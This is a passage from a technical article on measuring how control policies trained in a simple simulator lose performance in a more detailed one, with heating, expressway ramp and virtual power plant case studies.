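The drop in a baseline's score gives a rough estimate of the added difficulty. In the example, the fixed rule loses 3 points and the learned policy loses 18, which leaves 15 points attributable to the policy's dependence on L. This calculation assumes that the added difficulty lowers every controller's score by the same amount. That assumption fails when heating is slower in H, as in the earlier office example, because a rule that heats all night loses nothing even though the best achievable score has fallen.

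The baseline may also depend on L. If its designer tuned the thresholds in L, its drop includes some of the effect that the researcher wants to isolate, so the excess drop is too small. A baseline that already scores close to the minimum can't drop much further, which makes the excess drop too large.

Researchers who study image classifiers face the same problem. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80 to 75 per cent accuracy on a changed test and another that falls from 90 to 76. They would call the model with the 5-point drop more robust, although it is less accurate on both tests. To allow for different starting points, they fit a trend $\beta$ through 78 ordinary models and measure how far a model lies above it:

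$$\rho(f) = acc_2(f) - \beta(acc_1(f))$$

This measure is called effective robustness. It is like the excess drop with the sign reversed, but it compares a model with a typical model of the same original accuracy, so it requires many models. In the invented example, a line fitted to the fixed rule and MPC gives a predicted score of 81 in H for a controller that scores 90 in L. That is higher than the best known policy's score, so two controllers are too few to fit a trend.

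Taori and colleagues also require that a robustness method raise the actual score on the changed test. Classifiers trained to resist deliberately altered images scored 6.7 percentage points above the trend on a test with neighbouring video frames. But among models of one common design, this training lowered accuracy on that test by 8.5 points. Domain randomization could likewise shrink a control policy's performance drop while making the policy worse in both simulators.

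A policy trained in H by the same method gives a more direct estimate of what dependence on L costs. Call it $\pi_H$, and call the transferred policy $\pi_L$. The drop then splits exactly:

$$D(\pi_L) = \underbrace{J_L(\pi_L) - J_H(\pi_H)}_{\text{change in attainable score}} + \underbrace{J_H(\pi_H) - J_H(\pi_L)}_{\text{loss from training in L}}$$

If the policy with 80 points in the example was trained this way, 10 points of the learned policy's 18-point drop come from the change in attainable score and 8 from having trained in L. The estimate from the baseline was 3 and 15, and I would not trust either split on its own.

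The policy $\pi_H$ may be far from the best one for H. If H is slow, the researcher may have to stop training early, or may reuse the training settings that suited L. The score of $\pi_H$ is then too low, so H looks harder than it is and the loss from training in L looks too small, or even negative. Zhou and colleagues' agent trained on the physical setup scored 0.49, so about 11.1 of the 11.6 points lost are due to the change in attainable score and less than half a point to training in simulation. But the average person, who doesn't have to look through a camera, scores 1, so 0.49 may be well below what is possible. The physical game also kept running while the agent chose an action, whereas the simulated game waited.

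### Whether L ranks the policies correctly

Engineers often use L only to choose between policies. If every policy scores exactly 30 points lower in H than in L, L overestimates the scores in H but still ranks the policies correctly. Rank agreement measures how closely the rankings in L and H match.

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed the sim-versus-real correlation coefficient. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the policies' scores in simulation, $x_i$, and in reality, $y_i$:

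$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over the policies. The same formula works for two simulators, with $x$ from L and $y$ from H. A value of 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Spearman's rank correlation replaces the scores with positions in the ranking. If there are $n$ policies without ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s positions in L and H, then

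$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, found both measures wanting. Pearson correlation penalises a simulator that ranks every policy correctly but does not reproduce the scores in a straight line. It can also swing widely on small amounts of noise when the policies have similar scores. Spearman correlation counts every swap in the ranking equally, whether the policies differ by one point or by fifty. Their alternative, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), weights each swap by the difference in the scores that matter, which here are those in H:

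$$MMRV = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\; |J_H(\pi_i) - J_H(\pi_j)| \times \mathbf{1}\big[\text{L and H order } i \text{ and } j \text{ differently}\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if the orders differ and 0 otherwise. Lower values are better, and 0 means that L misordered no pairs. The next table uses the same three invented controllers, with two alternative versions of H in which the learned policy does worse.

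| Invented scores | L | H, version A | H, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 60 | 57 | 57 |
| MPC | 75 | 69 | 69 |
| Learned policy | 90 | 66 | 58 |
| Pearson correlation with L | | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Spearman correlation with L | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MMRV | | 2 | 7.3 |

The learned policy and MPC swap places between L and H in both versions. Each moves by one position, so the Spearman correlation is $1 - 6 \times 2/24 = 0.5$. In version A, their scores in H differ by 3 points, so the worst violation is 0 for the fixed rule and 3 for each of the other two, an average of 2. In version B, the difference is 11 points and the average is 7.3. An engineer who relied on L would choose the learned policy both times, losing 3 points in version A and 11 in version B.

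Ranking measures need care when policies tie in L. Eight of the nine navigation policies that Kadian and colleagues tested succeeded almost every time in simulation, so there was little difference to rank them by. If all three invented controllers had scored 90 in L, both correlations would be undefined, because they would require division by zero. MMRV can still be computed, but Li and colleagues' formula uses strict inequalities, so it counts a tie in L only against the policy with the lower score in H. With the original scores of 57, 69 and 72 in H, the worst violations would be 15, 3 and 0, and MMRV, their mean, would be 6.

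Recent work tends to report more than one of these measures. *SimFoundry* (2026) gives Pearson correlation and MMRV, while *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) favors rank-based measures for choosing between policies. All of these measures depend on which policies the researcher includes. Adding one very poor policy can raise the Pearson correlation without making L any better at separating the good ones. Small sets of policies also give weak evidence, since a random ordering of three policies would be correct one time in six.

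### How to run the comparison

A fair comparison uses the same scenarios in both simulators. Kadian and colleagues, for example, gave each policy identical starting points, directions and goals in simulation and in the laboratory. Matching the scenarios removes much of the noise from the comparison. Suppose that, across scenarios, scores have a standard deviation of 10 in each simulator and a correlation of 0.9 between the two. The difference between matched scores then has a standard deviation of 4.5, against 14.1 for unmatched scores, so the researcher needs a tenth as many episodes for the same precision.

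Starting both simulators' random number generators with the same seed may not make their events match. If H draws extra random numbers for sensor noise, every later event can differ from the corresponding event in L. It is safer to save the weather, arrivals and starting positions in a file and replay them in both simulators.

The reward must also have the same meaning in both simulators. Its weights should stay fixed, because a heavier penalty for discomfort in H would produce a drop even if the temperatures were identical. If the time step differs, the rewards and discount factor need adjusting. A simulator with quarter-hour steps adds up four times as many rewards per day as an hourly one, so each reward should count a quarter as much. A discount factor of 0.99 per hour becomes $0.99^{1/4}$, or about 0.9975, per quarter-hour.

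The score in L should come from scenarios that played no part in choosing the policy. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimisation bias for a policy with parameters $\theta$, chosen for its average score $\hat{J}_n$ over $n$ randomly varied simulators:

$$b = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat{J}_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_\theta J(\theta) \;\ge\; 0$$

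$J$ is the average over all possible variations. Suppose ten policies all have a true score of 80, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 88 on average. Measuring the drop from 88 would overstate it by about 8 points, and retesting the selected policy on fresh scenarios in L would remove this excess on average. Retesting would not remove the advantage a policy gets from an error that L makes in every scenario, and the measured drop should include the loss of that advantage.

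Reinforcement learning also gives different policies when the same training is repeated with different seeds. A thousand test episodes with one trained policy measure that policy precisely, but reveal little about the training method. The learned policy's averages of 90 and 72 could come from three training runs in very different ways:

| Training run (invented) | Score in L | Score in H, case 1 | Drop, case 1 | Score in H, case 2 | Drop, case 2 |
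|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 62 | 18 | 82 | −2 |
| 2 | 90 | 72 | 18 | 72 | 18 |
| 3 | 100 | 82 | 18 | 62 | 38 |

The two cases have the same average scores and the same spread. In case 1 every run loses 18 points, but in case 2 the run with the best score in L has the worst score in H, so choosing the best run in L would be a mistake. Only the drops of the individual runs show this difference, so researchers should calculate them before averaging. The order of calculation also changes the result for relative drops. In case 2, the three runs' relative drops average 18.5 per cent, while the relative drop in the average score is 20 per cent.

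Three runs are rarely enough. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games and drew smaller samples from the results. Median scores from the usual few runs varied enough to rank algorithms in the wrong order, and reliable comparisons of medians needed roughly 50 to 100 runs. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, because it is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and varies less than the median. They also found that reporting the best score during training, instead of the score at the end, could change results by more than the real difference between algorithms. Every method should therefore use the same rule for selecting a policy.

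Researchers can use bootstrap confidence intervals to show the uncertainty in the average performance drop. They draw training runs at random with replacement, keeping each run's scores in the training simulator (L) and the higher-fidelity one (H) together, and calculate the average drop. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of these averages form the interval. If there are several tasks, the runs are drawn separately for each one. With only three runs, the intervals tend to be too narrow. To compare two controllers, researchers should calculate an interval for the difference between their drops, since two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear.

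Evaluations should also report failure counts alongside averages. The learned policy's average of 72 points in H could mean 72 in every episode, or 90 in four episodes out of five and 0 in the fifth. For a walking robot, the second pattern might mean a fall in one trial out of five. Aljalbout and colleagues add that policies with equal success rates can fail in different ways, some far more serious in practice, so the counts should distinguish between kinds of failure. Even if a policy completes 100 independent episodes without a failure, its true failure rate could still be up to about 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

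## Heating and cooling control moved from hourly to quarter-hourly simulation

The experiment by Jang and colleagues is one of the simplest examples of sim-to-sim transfer, because L and H use the same program, EnergyPlus. Both simulate the five-zone building, with a time step of one hour in L and 15 minutes in H. In H, the policies still chose new setpoints once an hour, and the researchers repeated each choice for four steps.

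Every controller ran in six weather settings. One uses weather recorded in Arizona, and the other five are artificial extremes: a hot drought, a wet and windy storm, a humid heatwave, a cold snap and erratic weather. No policy trained on these exact extremes. The results are averages over five trials.

### How ActivePLR chooses training weather

Ordinary reinforcement learning used only the Arizona weather for training. Domain randomization drew the weather settings at random from wide ranges, such as −31 to 61 °C for outdoor temperature. Jang and colleagues suspect that much of this weather was too unrealistic to be useful. Their own methods search for weather that is unfamiliar to the policy but not too different from Arizona's.

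The simpler of these methods, ActiveRL, relies on the critic, a second neural network that learns to predict future reward during training. To estimate the critic's uncertainty, the algorithm switches off about a tenth of its units at random, records the prediction, and repeats this ten times. If the predictions differ widely, the critic has probably seen few similar situations. The weather settings φ are part of the critic's input, so the algorithm can calculate which small change in the weather would make the predictions differ more. It makes 91 such changes in a row to increase

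$$O(\phi) = \text{variance of the predictions} - 0.5\,\lVert \phi - \phi_0 \rVert$$

where $\phi_0$ is the Arizona weather. The second term penalises distance from it. The policy then trains for a simulated year in the resulting weather before the next search.

ActivePLR adds a memory of the weather settings it has found, an idea taken from an earlier method called prioritised level replay. It sometimes reuses a stored setting instead of searching for another. It is more likely to reuse settings where the critic's predictions were most wrong and those it has not used recently. Robust prioritised level replay, one of the methods in the comparison, has a similar memory but fills it with random weather and trains only on the settings it reuses.

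In the hourly simulator, ActivePLR scored 9 per cent better than ordinary reinforcement learning in the Arizona weather and 3 per cent better on average across all six settings.

### The drops and the scores behind them

All the learned policies did worse at 15-minute steps:

| Controller | Training weather | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Arizona | 8.5% |
| Domain randomization | Random | About 7% |
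| Robust prioritised level replay | Random, with reuse | About 7% |
| ActiveRL | Chosen by uncertainty | 6.1% |
| ActivePLR | Chosen by uncertainty, with reuse | 3.1% |
| Rule-based | None | Very small or none |
| Random | None | Very small or none |

Ordinary reinforcement learning had the largest drop, but it still scored better in H than domain randomization and robust prioritised level replay. If its average score in L is set to −100, its score in H is −108.5. A method that loses 7 per cent must score below about −101.4 in L to score worse than that in H. Random weather therefore reduced the drop slightly but made the policies worse in both simulators.

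ActivePLR reduced the drop and raised the score. On the same scale, it starts at −97 and falls to about −100, so its lead over ordinary reinforcement learning grows from 3 points to 8.5. Five trials may be too few to separate 6.1 from 7 per cent, but the difference between 3.1 and 8.5 per cent is much larger. Jang and colleagues did not expect ActivePLR to transfer better than ActiveRL, since the two had scored about the same in L, and they offer only tentative explanations.

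The paper also reports that the rule-based and random controllers still had the worst absolute rewards in H. For the rule, this is hard to reconcile with the other results. Suppose the rule scores −100 in every weather setting in both simulators. Domain randomization beat it by 9 per cent in the Arizona weather and did about as well in the five extremes, so domain randomization would average −98.5 in L. A 7 per cent drop would take that to about −105, which is worse than the rule. The published ranking could hold only if the Arizona weather accounted for nearly three quarters of the rule's total penalty, or if "about as well" meant a lead of several per cent. The paper plots the rewards without listing them, so it is uncertain whether the rule or domain randomization did better in H.

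### What the random controller's small drop means

Jang and colleagues say the rule-based and random controllers should lose little performance because they are not data-driven. But these two controllers also respond little to the building, unlike the learned policies.

The random controller draws a heating setpoint between 15 and 22.5 °C and a cooling setpoint between 22.5 and 30 °C, regardless of conditions. The rule keeps the building between 26 and 29 °C in summer and between 20 and 23.5 °C in winter, and switches the equipment off when the building is empty. It uses only the date and the number of occupants, which do not depend on the time step, so it chooses the same setpoints in L and H. A learned policy also uses quantities that do depend on the time step, such as indoor temperature and power demand, so it may choose different setpoints.

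The random controller's small drop suggests that the finer simulation does not lower every controller's score. It also suggests that the researchers put the two scores on the same scale, since adding up four times as many rewards would have roughly quadrupled the penalty. This controller changes its setpoints every hour, so frequent changes are not enough to cause a large loss. The loss seems to depend on how the learned policies match their setpoints to the building's state, although several errors could also have cancelled out in the random controller's case.

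The random controller transfers almost perfectly but performs terribly, so a small drop is not evidence of skill. Dividing by a larger penalty doesn't explain a small drop either. Based on the published percentages for the Arizona weather, ordinary reinforcement learning scores about −84 when the rule scores −100. A loss of 7 points would be 8.3 per cent for the learned policy and 7 per cent for the rule, which is still far from zero.

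Researchers could test the explanation in two ways that the paper does not report. First, they could add a handwritten rule that responds to indoor temperature, like the feedback rule in *SINERGYM*. If that rule lost as much as the learned policies, the absence of training data would not explain the difference. Second, they could record a learned policy's setpoints in L and replay them in H. If the replay also lost 8.5 per cent, the setpoints themselves would be badly suited to the finer simulation. If it lost almost nothing, the cause would be the policy's reactions to changed readings.

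### What the time step changes

*Time Step Considerations When Simulating Dynamic Behavior of High-Performance Homes* (2013), by Tabares-Velasco, measures the effect of the time step alone. It simulates a house in Sacramento in EnergyPlus with a fixed thermostat schedule. The thermostat is set to 21 °C from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m., so the house stores some cooling, then to 26 °C until 8 p.m.

| | 60-minute steps | 15-minute steps | 1-minute steps | Measured in the house |
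|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling energy over the day (kWh) | 7.78 | 7.98 | 8.08 | 9.56 |
| Afternoon peak (kW) | 1.0 | 1.81 | 1.85 | 2.2 |

Moving from hourly to quarter-hourly steps raises the day's energy use by 2.6 per cent, but the afternoon peak by 81 per cent. The energy bill for a controller that repeats a fixed schedule would therefore change little, unless the tariff charges for peaks. After the thermostat moves to 26 °C, the room in the hourly simulation warms so slowly that it never reaches the new setpoint. A policy trained on this slow response could time its setpoints badly. These findings fit the results of Jang and colleagues, but one house on one day is not enough to confirm them for their building.

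The 20 per cent threshold for discomfort in their reward may also contribute to the drop, because a policy can save energy by keeping discomfort just below it. Suppose 26, 18, 15 and 13 per cent are dissatisfied in the four quarters of an hour. The hourly average is 18, so an hourly simulator subtracts nothing. A quarter-hourly simulator penalises the first quarter, which subtracts 0.325 points when averaged over the hour, more than the 0.25 points for running the equipment at 5,000 watts. The quarter-hourly penalty can also be the smaller one when the hourly average is slightly above 20, but training favours policies that stay below the threshold, whereas the random controller has no such tendency. Jang and colleagues report the drop only for the combined reward, so the contributions of energy and discomfort are unknown.

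Part of the drop may reflect an unusually coarse L. Big Ladder Software's reference page recommends hourly steps only in the rare cases where a building has no heating or cooling equipment and accuracy is not a concern. For buildings with such equipment, it suggests ten-minute steps, which are finer than even H's 15-minute steps. An obvious remedy would be to train at the finer step. In Tabares-Velasco's tests, simulations with one-minute steps took only about eight times as long to run as those with hourly steps, despite having 60 times as many steps. But the experiment did not include a policy trained at 15-minute steps, so it doesn't show how much of the 8.5 per cent drop such training would have avoided.

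### Two time steps and a real building

The Sacramento measurements give a rough idea of how much of the gap between simulation and reality comes from the time step. Moving from hourly to quarter-hourly steps changes the day's simulated energy use by 0.20 kWh, but the quarter-hourly result is still 1.58 kWh below the measured value. Tabares-Velasco includes the measurements only for reference, because many other factors could be involved. For example, at both step sizes the simulation runs the air conditioner continuously at part load, whereas the real one switched on and off.

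Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, encountered more of these errors in an occupied house in Madrid near the end of the heating season. They trained a policy in a detailed EnergyPlus model of the house, then used it from 24 March to 5 April 2026 to control a heat pump and the valves of the underfloor heating. Sunlight through a large glass front warmed the rooms more than the model predicted. The house lacked two of the sensor readings used in the simulation. Showers released bursts of moisture that spread through open bathroom doors, and residents who expected a faster response kept adjusting the thermostat. When the valves' wireless connection failed, a command could be delayed until the next decision half an hour later. A shorter time step would not add any of these effects to a simulator.

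The policy kept most rooms comfortable without further training in the house, but the team had already retrained it without the missing sensors and used measurements from the house to correct the simulated humidity and sunshine. The system worked in mild weather, but the field trial had no baseline controller, so it doesn't show whether the system worked better than an ordinary thermostat.

Before the field trial, Manjavacas and colleagues had tested a policy in simulated versions of another house with leakier walls, worse windows and older materials. On average, the rooms stayed within about 0.1 °C of the comfort range in most versions and within about 0.5 °C in the worst. Energy use rose in every version. Changing the building covers more possible modelling errors than changing the time step. However, a leaky house needs more heat under any controller, so a baseline would be needed to tell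 how much of the extra energy use was due to the policy.

They also found that acting every five minutes was not substantially better than acting less often, because underfloor heating responds slowly. This may not hold for the five-zone building, which heats and cools the air directly and so may respond faster. If it did hold, the hourly decisions would explain little of the loss at 15-minute steps.

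### The margin over a well-tuned rule

How much a drop matters depends on the learned policy's lead over the alternatives. In the Arizona weather, ActivePLR beat the rule by 24 per cent in L, but the rule was a weak baseline. In summer it lets the building reach 29 °C, 5 °C above the conventional setting, before cooling it. The reward penalises discomfort, so a rule with lower summer limits might have scored much better.

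In *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026) compared learned controllers with stronger baselines. They used Modelica, a language for simulating physical systems, to model four control problems for a Brisbane office. For three of them, they also estimated the best achievable result, either by trying every candidate action in each hour or by planning with perfect knowledge of the future. The table gives savings relative to a fixed setpoint or, in the last row, to a system without storage.

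| Task | Best rule | Learned controller | Estimated optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling the office before electricity prices rise | 12.0% | 5.6% | Not computed |
| Choosing the condenser water temperature and number of chillers | 1.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Choosing the chilled water temperature | 0% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Storing chilled water in a tank | 6.3% | 7.8% | 17.4% |

In the two tasks with little storage, the learned controllers found the best available strategy, but it was only 1.3 and 0.18 per cent better than the best rule. For the condenser water, that rule keeps the water 4 °C above the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach. With the storage tank, the best available strategy was 11.1 percentage points better than the best rule, and the learned controller gained 1.5 of those points. The controller from a second training run saved only 4.0 per cent, less than the best rule.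 In the pre-cooling task, a hand-tuned rule saved about twice as much as the learned controller.

Except in the pre-cooling task, Zhao and colleagues trained and tested their controllers in the same simulator, so these results do not include a transfer loss. Even a small loss would matter, because in the chilled water task two ways of running the same model differ by 0.6 per cent, more than three times the learned controller's lead. Zhao and colleagues therefore trust the finding that the margin is small, but not the ranking of controllers with nearly equal energy use. During training, controllers also quickly exploited any physically impossible source of free cooling in the models, which can create a lead in L that no real plant would reproduce. An 8.5 per cent loss of reward is not directly comparable with a 1.3 per cent saving in electricity, but a loss near that size would reverse the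 result.

### A learned controller that beat the best rule

A simple training model does not always lead to a poor result in a real building. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues highlight a field test that Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024) report in *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*. The test took place in a 23-square-metre office in Switzerland with a cooling system built into its ceiling. The policy controlled the system's supply valve to keep the room between 22 and 24 °C. The team had trained it in a simplified model of heat storage and resistance, of the same general kind as the one-store room. They had fitted this model to data from the building.

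In simulation, the policy used 15 to 50 per cent less energy than three rules and reduced temperature violations by 25 per cent. Over two summer months in the office, it improved temperature control by 68 per cent compared with the best rule, without using more energy. An office can run only one controller at a time, so Silvestri and colleagues adjusted the comparison for outdoor temperature and sunshine. The result comes from one room and one season, but it compares the policy directly with a strong rule in a real building, which the time-step experiment did not do. Fitting the model to the actual building may have mattered more than adding detail. The ceiling also responds slowly, so errors lasting a few minutes probably have little effect.

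Such tests are still uncommon. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite an earlier review in which only 11 per cent of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had reached a real building. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark for controllers that must work in many buildings, cites a different review that found inconsistent savings across more than a hundred field deployments.

Future comparisons will also need more than one rule. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that scores policies at five-minute steps in six unseen simulated buildings, each under five unseen climates. None of the four handwritten controllers it provides is best everywhere. In hot and humid weather, for example, a fixed setpoint can beat more elaborate rules. A learned policy's excess drop could therefore depend on which rule it is compared with, even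 between the same two simulators. The competition closes in January 2027, and the organisers plan to test the best entries at four real sites afterwards.

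## Expressway ramps and a virtual power plant moved from aggregate to detailed models

In the heating experiment, L and H were the same program with different time steps. He and colleagues instead tested policies in evaluation simulators that contain mechanisms the training simulators leave out. They did this for two unrelated tasks: opening and closing expressway on-ramps, and running a virtual power plant, which is a group of solar panels, batteries and flexible loads that an operator manages as if it were a single plant.

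### What the fast traffic model omits

The road is a 14.8-kilometre stretch of expressway in Changchun, China, mostly three lanes wide. It has four off-ramps and eight on-ramps that a controller can open or close. The training simulator is a link transmission model, which divides the road into links and counts the vehicles entering and leaving each one. Every five seconds, it compares the number of vehicles waiting to pass a merge, $d$, with the number the next link can accept, $s$, and moves the smaller number:

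$$q = \min(d,\, s)$$

Real merges carry less traffic than this once a queue forms. *A Second Order Model of Capacity Drop at Expressway Lane-Drop Bottlenecks* (Hattori and Wada, 2025) says that the flow out of a congested bottleneck is about 10 per cent lower than before the congestion. The two main explanations are that lane changes disturb the traffic and that drivers accelerate slowly as they leave the queue. *Capacity Drop at Freeway Ramp Merges with Its Replication* (2023) reports drops of 5 to 30 per cent from field data. At one merge in Shanghai, the flow peaked at about 4,200 vehicles an hour and then stayed at about 3,700.

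The minimum rule cannot reproduce this capacity drop, as Jin, Gan and Lebacque (2013), in *A kinematic wave theory of capacity drop*, point out. However long the queue, the rule still fills the road downstream to its full capacity. They therefore add a lower capacity, $C_*$, that applies whenever more vehicles arrive than the road can accept:

$$q = \begin{cases} d & \text{if } d \le s \\ \min(s,\, C_*) & \text{if } d > s \end{cases}$$

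In He and colleagues' fast model, three lanes can carry 5,400 vehicles an hour. If 5,500 arrive, the minimum rule lets 5,400 through, but a 10 per cent capacity drop would reduce that to 4,860. Jin and colleagues describe avoiding or delaying this loss as an important motivation for ramp control, yet it never occurs in the fast model used to train the policy. Closing a ramp can still help in that model, because a shorter queue on the main road delays fewer drivers heading for an off-ramp.

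The evaluation simulator, SUMO, adds lane changes and the gaps that drivers accept when merging, but it is unclear whether these produced a capacity drop in this experiment. The benchmark *Merging and diverging operations* tested SUMO on a simple merge of two single lanes, with most settings at their defaults, and found no capacity drop. In SUMO's basic mode, more than two-thirds of the vehicles passing the congested merge came from the ramp, which is unrealistic. The benchmark also switched off SUMO's random driver errors, so its finding of no capacity drop may not apply to a three-lane expressway with other settings.

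He and colleagues do not report a capacity drop in SUMO or compare its traffic flows with road measurements. Their results therefore show how policies perform in a more detailed simulator, but not whether the added detail matches real traffic in Changchun.

### What the fast power model omits

The virtual power plant serves an industrial park from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. It has up to 1,200 kilowatts of solar power, a battery that stores 1,800 kilowatt-hours, electric-vehicle chargers and air conditioning. The training simulator only balances total supply against total demand.

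The evaluation simulator, OpenDSS, adds the feeder, the line that distributes electricity to customers, with its losses and limits. If a command would move a voltage more than 5 per cent from its nominal value or overload a line, the simulation scales back all the controllable power flows until the limits are met, which is called curtailment. Curtailment can later lead to extra energy purchases, undercharged cars or a building that is too warm.

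The score is the operating cost in yuan. It includes the electricity bill, penalties for undercharged cars and uncomfortable temperatures, and 8 yuan for every kilowatt-hour imported above a contracted power limit. This limit is nominally 1,500 kilowatts, but the park's own demand can reach 1,800, so some charges for exceeding it are unavoidable.

The detailed model combines a standard test feeder with weather from Suzhou and published records of office electricity use and car charging. It therefore does not represent a particular plant, so nobody can check its results against one.

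### Eight controllers in 300 scenarios

The conventional controller for the expressway is a feedback rule. It closes a ramp when occupancy, a measure of how full the merge area is, rises above a threshold and reopens it when occupancy falls below a lower one. For the virtual power plant, the conventional controller is model predictive control (MPC), which replans the next hour every five minutes.

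End-to-end reinforcement learning replaces these controllers completely. Its policy opens or closes each ramp every minute in the expressway task, and sets the power of each device every five minutes in the virtual power plant task.

The other six controllers choose modes and leave the detailed actions to the conventional methods. A ramp's mode sets the gap between its two thresholds or keeps the ramp open. A device's mode determines how cautiously the optimiser uses the device, for example how much of the solar forecast the optimiser relies on. The fixed-mode controller keeps one combination of modes throughout. Hierarchical reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the modes, every three minutes for the ramps and every half hour for the power plant. Three language models, Qwen3-8B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose modes from a written description of the situation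 without training on the task. The sixth controller, He and colleagues' own method, is a version of Qwen3-8B that they trained further in the fast simulators.

Each task has 300 test scenarios, split equally among familiar patterns of traffic or energy demand, new patterns, and familiar patterns with more noise and worse forecasts. For the expressway task, the team discarded 38 per cent of candidate scenarios because they were never congested or were saturated from the start, so the results cover conditions in which control can make a difference.

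The team ran every test five times. The trained methods used a new training seed each time, and all controllers faced the same random disturbances. Within each task, the policies started from the same conditions in L and H.

### How much each controller lost

The road scores are the number of vehicles leaving the expressway in three hours, so higher is better. The power plant scores are costs in yuan, so lower is better.

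| Controller | Road, fast model | Road, SUMO | Drop | Plant, fast model | Plant, OpenDSS | Cost increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback rule or MPC | 16,295.2 | 15,592.5 | 4.31% | 31,954.0 | 34,171.6 | 6.94% |
| End-to-end reinforcement learning | 17,438.7 | 15,678.6 | 10.09% | 33,785.3 | 37,815.9 | 11.94% |
| Fixed modes | 16,584.2 | 15,818.0 | 4.62% | 31,981.3 | 34,277.8 | 7.18% |
| Hierarchical reinforcement learning | 17,043.9 | 16,131.8 | 5.35% | 30,684.7 | 33,515.2 | 9.23% |
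| Qwen3-8B, no task training | 16,312.6 | 15,270.7 | 6.39% | 34,025.2 | 36,876.2 | 8.38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16,630.6 | 15,659.7 | 5.84% | 32,655.5 | 35,143.8 | 7.62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16,601.7 | 15,613.0 | 5.96% | 32,761.7 | 35,319.9 | 7.81% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained by the team | 17,286.4 | 16,625.4 | 3.82% | 30,941.8 | 32,679.2 | 5.62% |

In the expressway case, moving from the aggregate to the detailed model reduces the feedback rule's result from 16,295.2 to 15,592.5 vehicles, a drop of 703, or 4.31 per cent. The result for end-to-end reinforcement learning falls from 17,438.7 to 15,678.6 vehicles, a drop of 1,760, or 10.09 per cent. Its excess drop over the rule's is therefore 1,057 vehicles, and its lead shrinks from 1,144 vehicles to 86.

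A lead of 86 vehicles is too small to rely on, since the policy's score in SUMO has a standard deviation of 181 across the five runs. The lead also depends on the type of scenario. The policy beats the rule by 254 vehicles with familiar patterns and by 108 with new ones, but trails it by 104 when there is more noise. Hierarchical reinforcement learning keeps more of its advantage over the rule, with its lead falling from 749 vehicles to 539.

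Moving the virtual power plant to the detailed model raises the cost of MPC by 2,218 yuan, or 6.94 per cent. The cost of hierarchical reinforcement learning rises by 2,831 yuan, or 9.23 per cent, which reduces its saving relative to MPC from 1,269 yuan to 656. An operator should still prefer the learned policy, despite its larger performance drop.

End-to-end reinforcement learning already cost 1,831 yuan more than MPC in the fast model, so testing in L alone would have been enough to reject it. The difference doubles in OpenDSS.

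The percentages for the two tasks are not directly comparable, because much of the power plant's cost comes from the park's own electricity use, which no controller can avoid.

In both tasks, the best controller in the fast model (L) is not the best in the detailed model (H). An engineer relying on L would choose end-to-end reinforcement learning for the road and hierarchical reinforcement learning for the power plant. In H, these choices are 947 vehicles and 836 yuan per scenario worse, respectively, than the best controller tested. The rank correlation between L and H is still 0.71 for the road and 0.95 for the power plant, so the fast models are more useful for discarding weak controllers than for choosing among the best.

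### Using up the safety margin

He and colleagues attribute hierarchical reinforcement learning's larger cost increase to operating closer to the feeder's limits. Suppose, for example, that a line can carry 1,000 kilowatts, but only H includes this limit. One plan peaks at 900 kilowatts and another at 1,100. In L, the second plan may score better because it uses the battery more fully when electricity is expensive. In H, the first plan runs unchanged, while the second loses 100 kilowatts at its peak. The first plan's unused 100 kilowatts are a safety margin that L does not reward.

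Several of the team's measurements in the detailed simulators are relevant to this explanation. A spillover is a one-minute interval in which a queue fills its ramp and blocks the street behind it.

| Controller | Average queue per ramp (vehicles) | Spillovers | Curtailed energy (kWh) | Energy not delivered to cars (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback rule or MPC | 12.4 | 3.1 | 412 | 86 |
| Hierarchical reinforcement learning | 13.6 | 3.8 | 528 | 71 |
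| End-to-end reinforcement learning | 18.9 | 7.6 | 1,348 | 393 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained by the team | 11.8 | 2.4 | 241 | 49 |

In the virtual power plant, controllers with more curtailed energy generally had larger cost increases. The correlation is 0.96 across all eight controllers and still 0.85 without end-to-end reinforcement learning, which is an outlier.

The curtailed energy is also large enough to explain the costs. Hierarchical reinforcement learning had 116 kilowatt-hours more curtailed than MPC. If all of this had been evening battery power, and the park had replaced it with imports above the contracted limit at up to 9.25 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the imports would have cost up to 1,073 yuan, compared with the policy's excess cost increase of 613 yuan.

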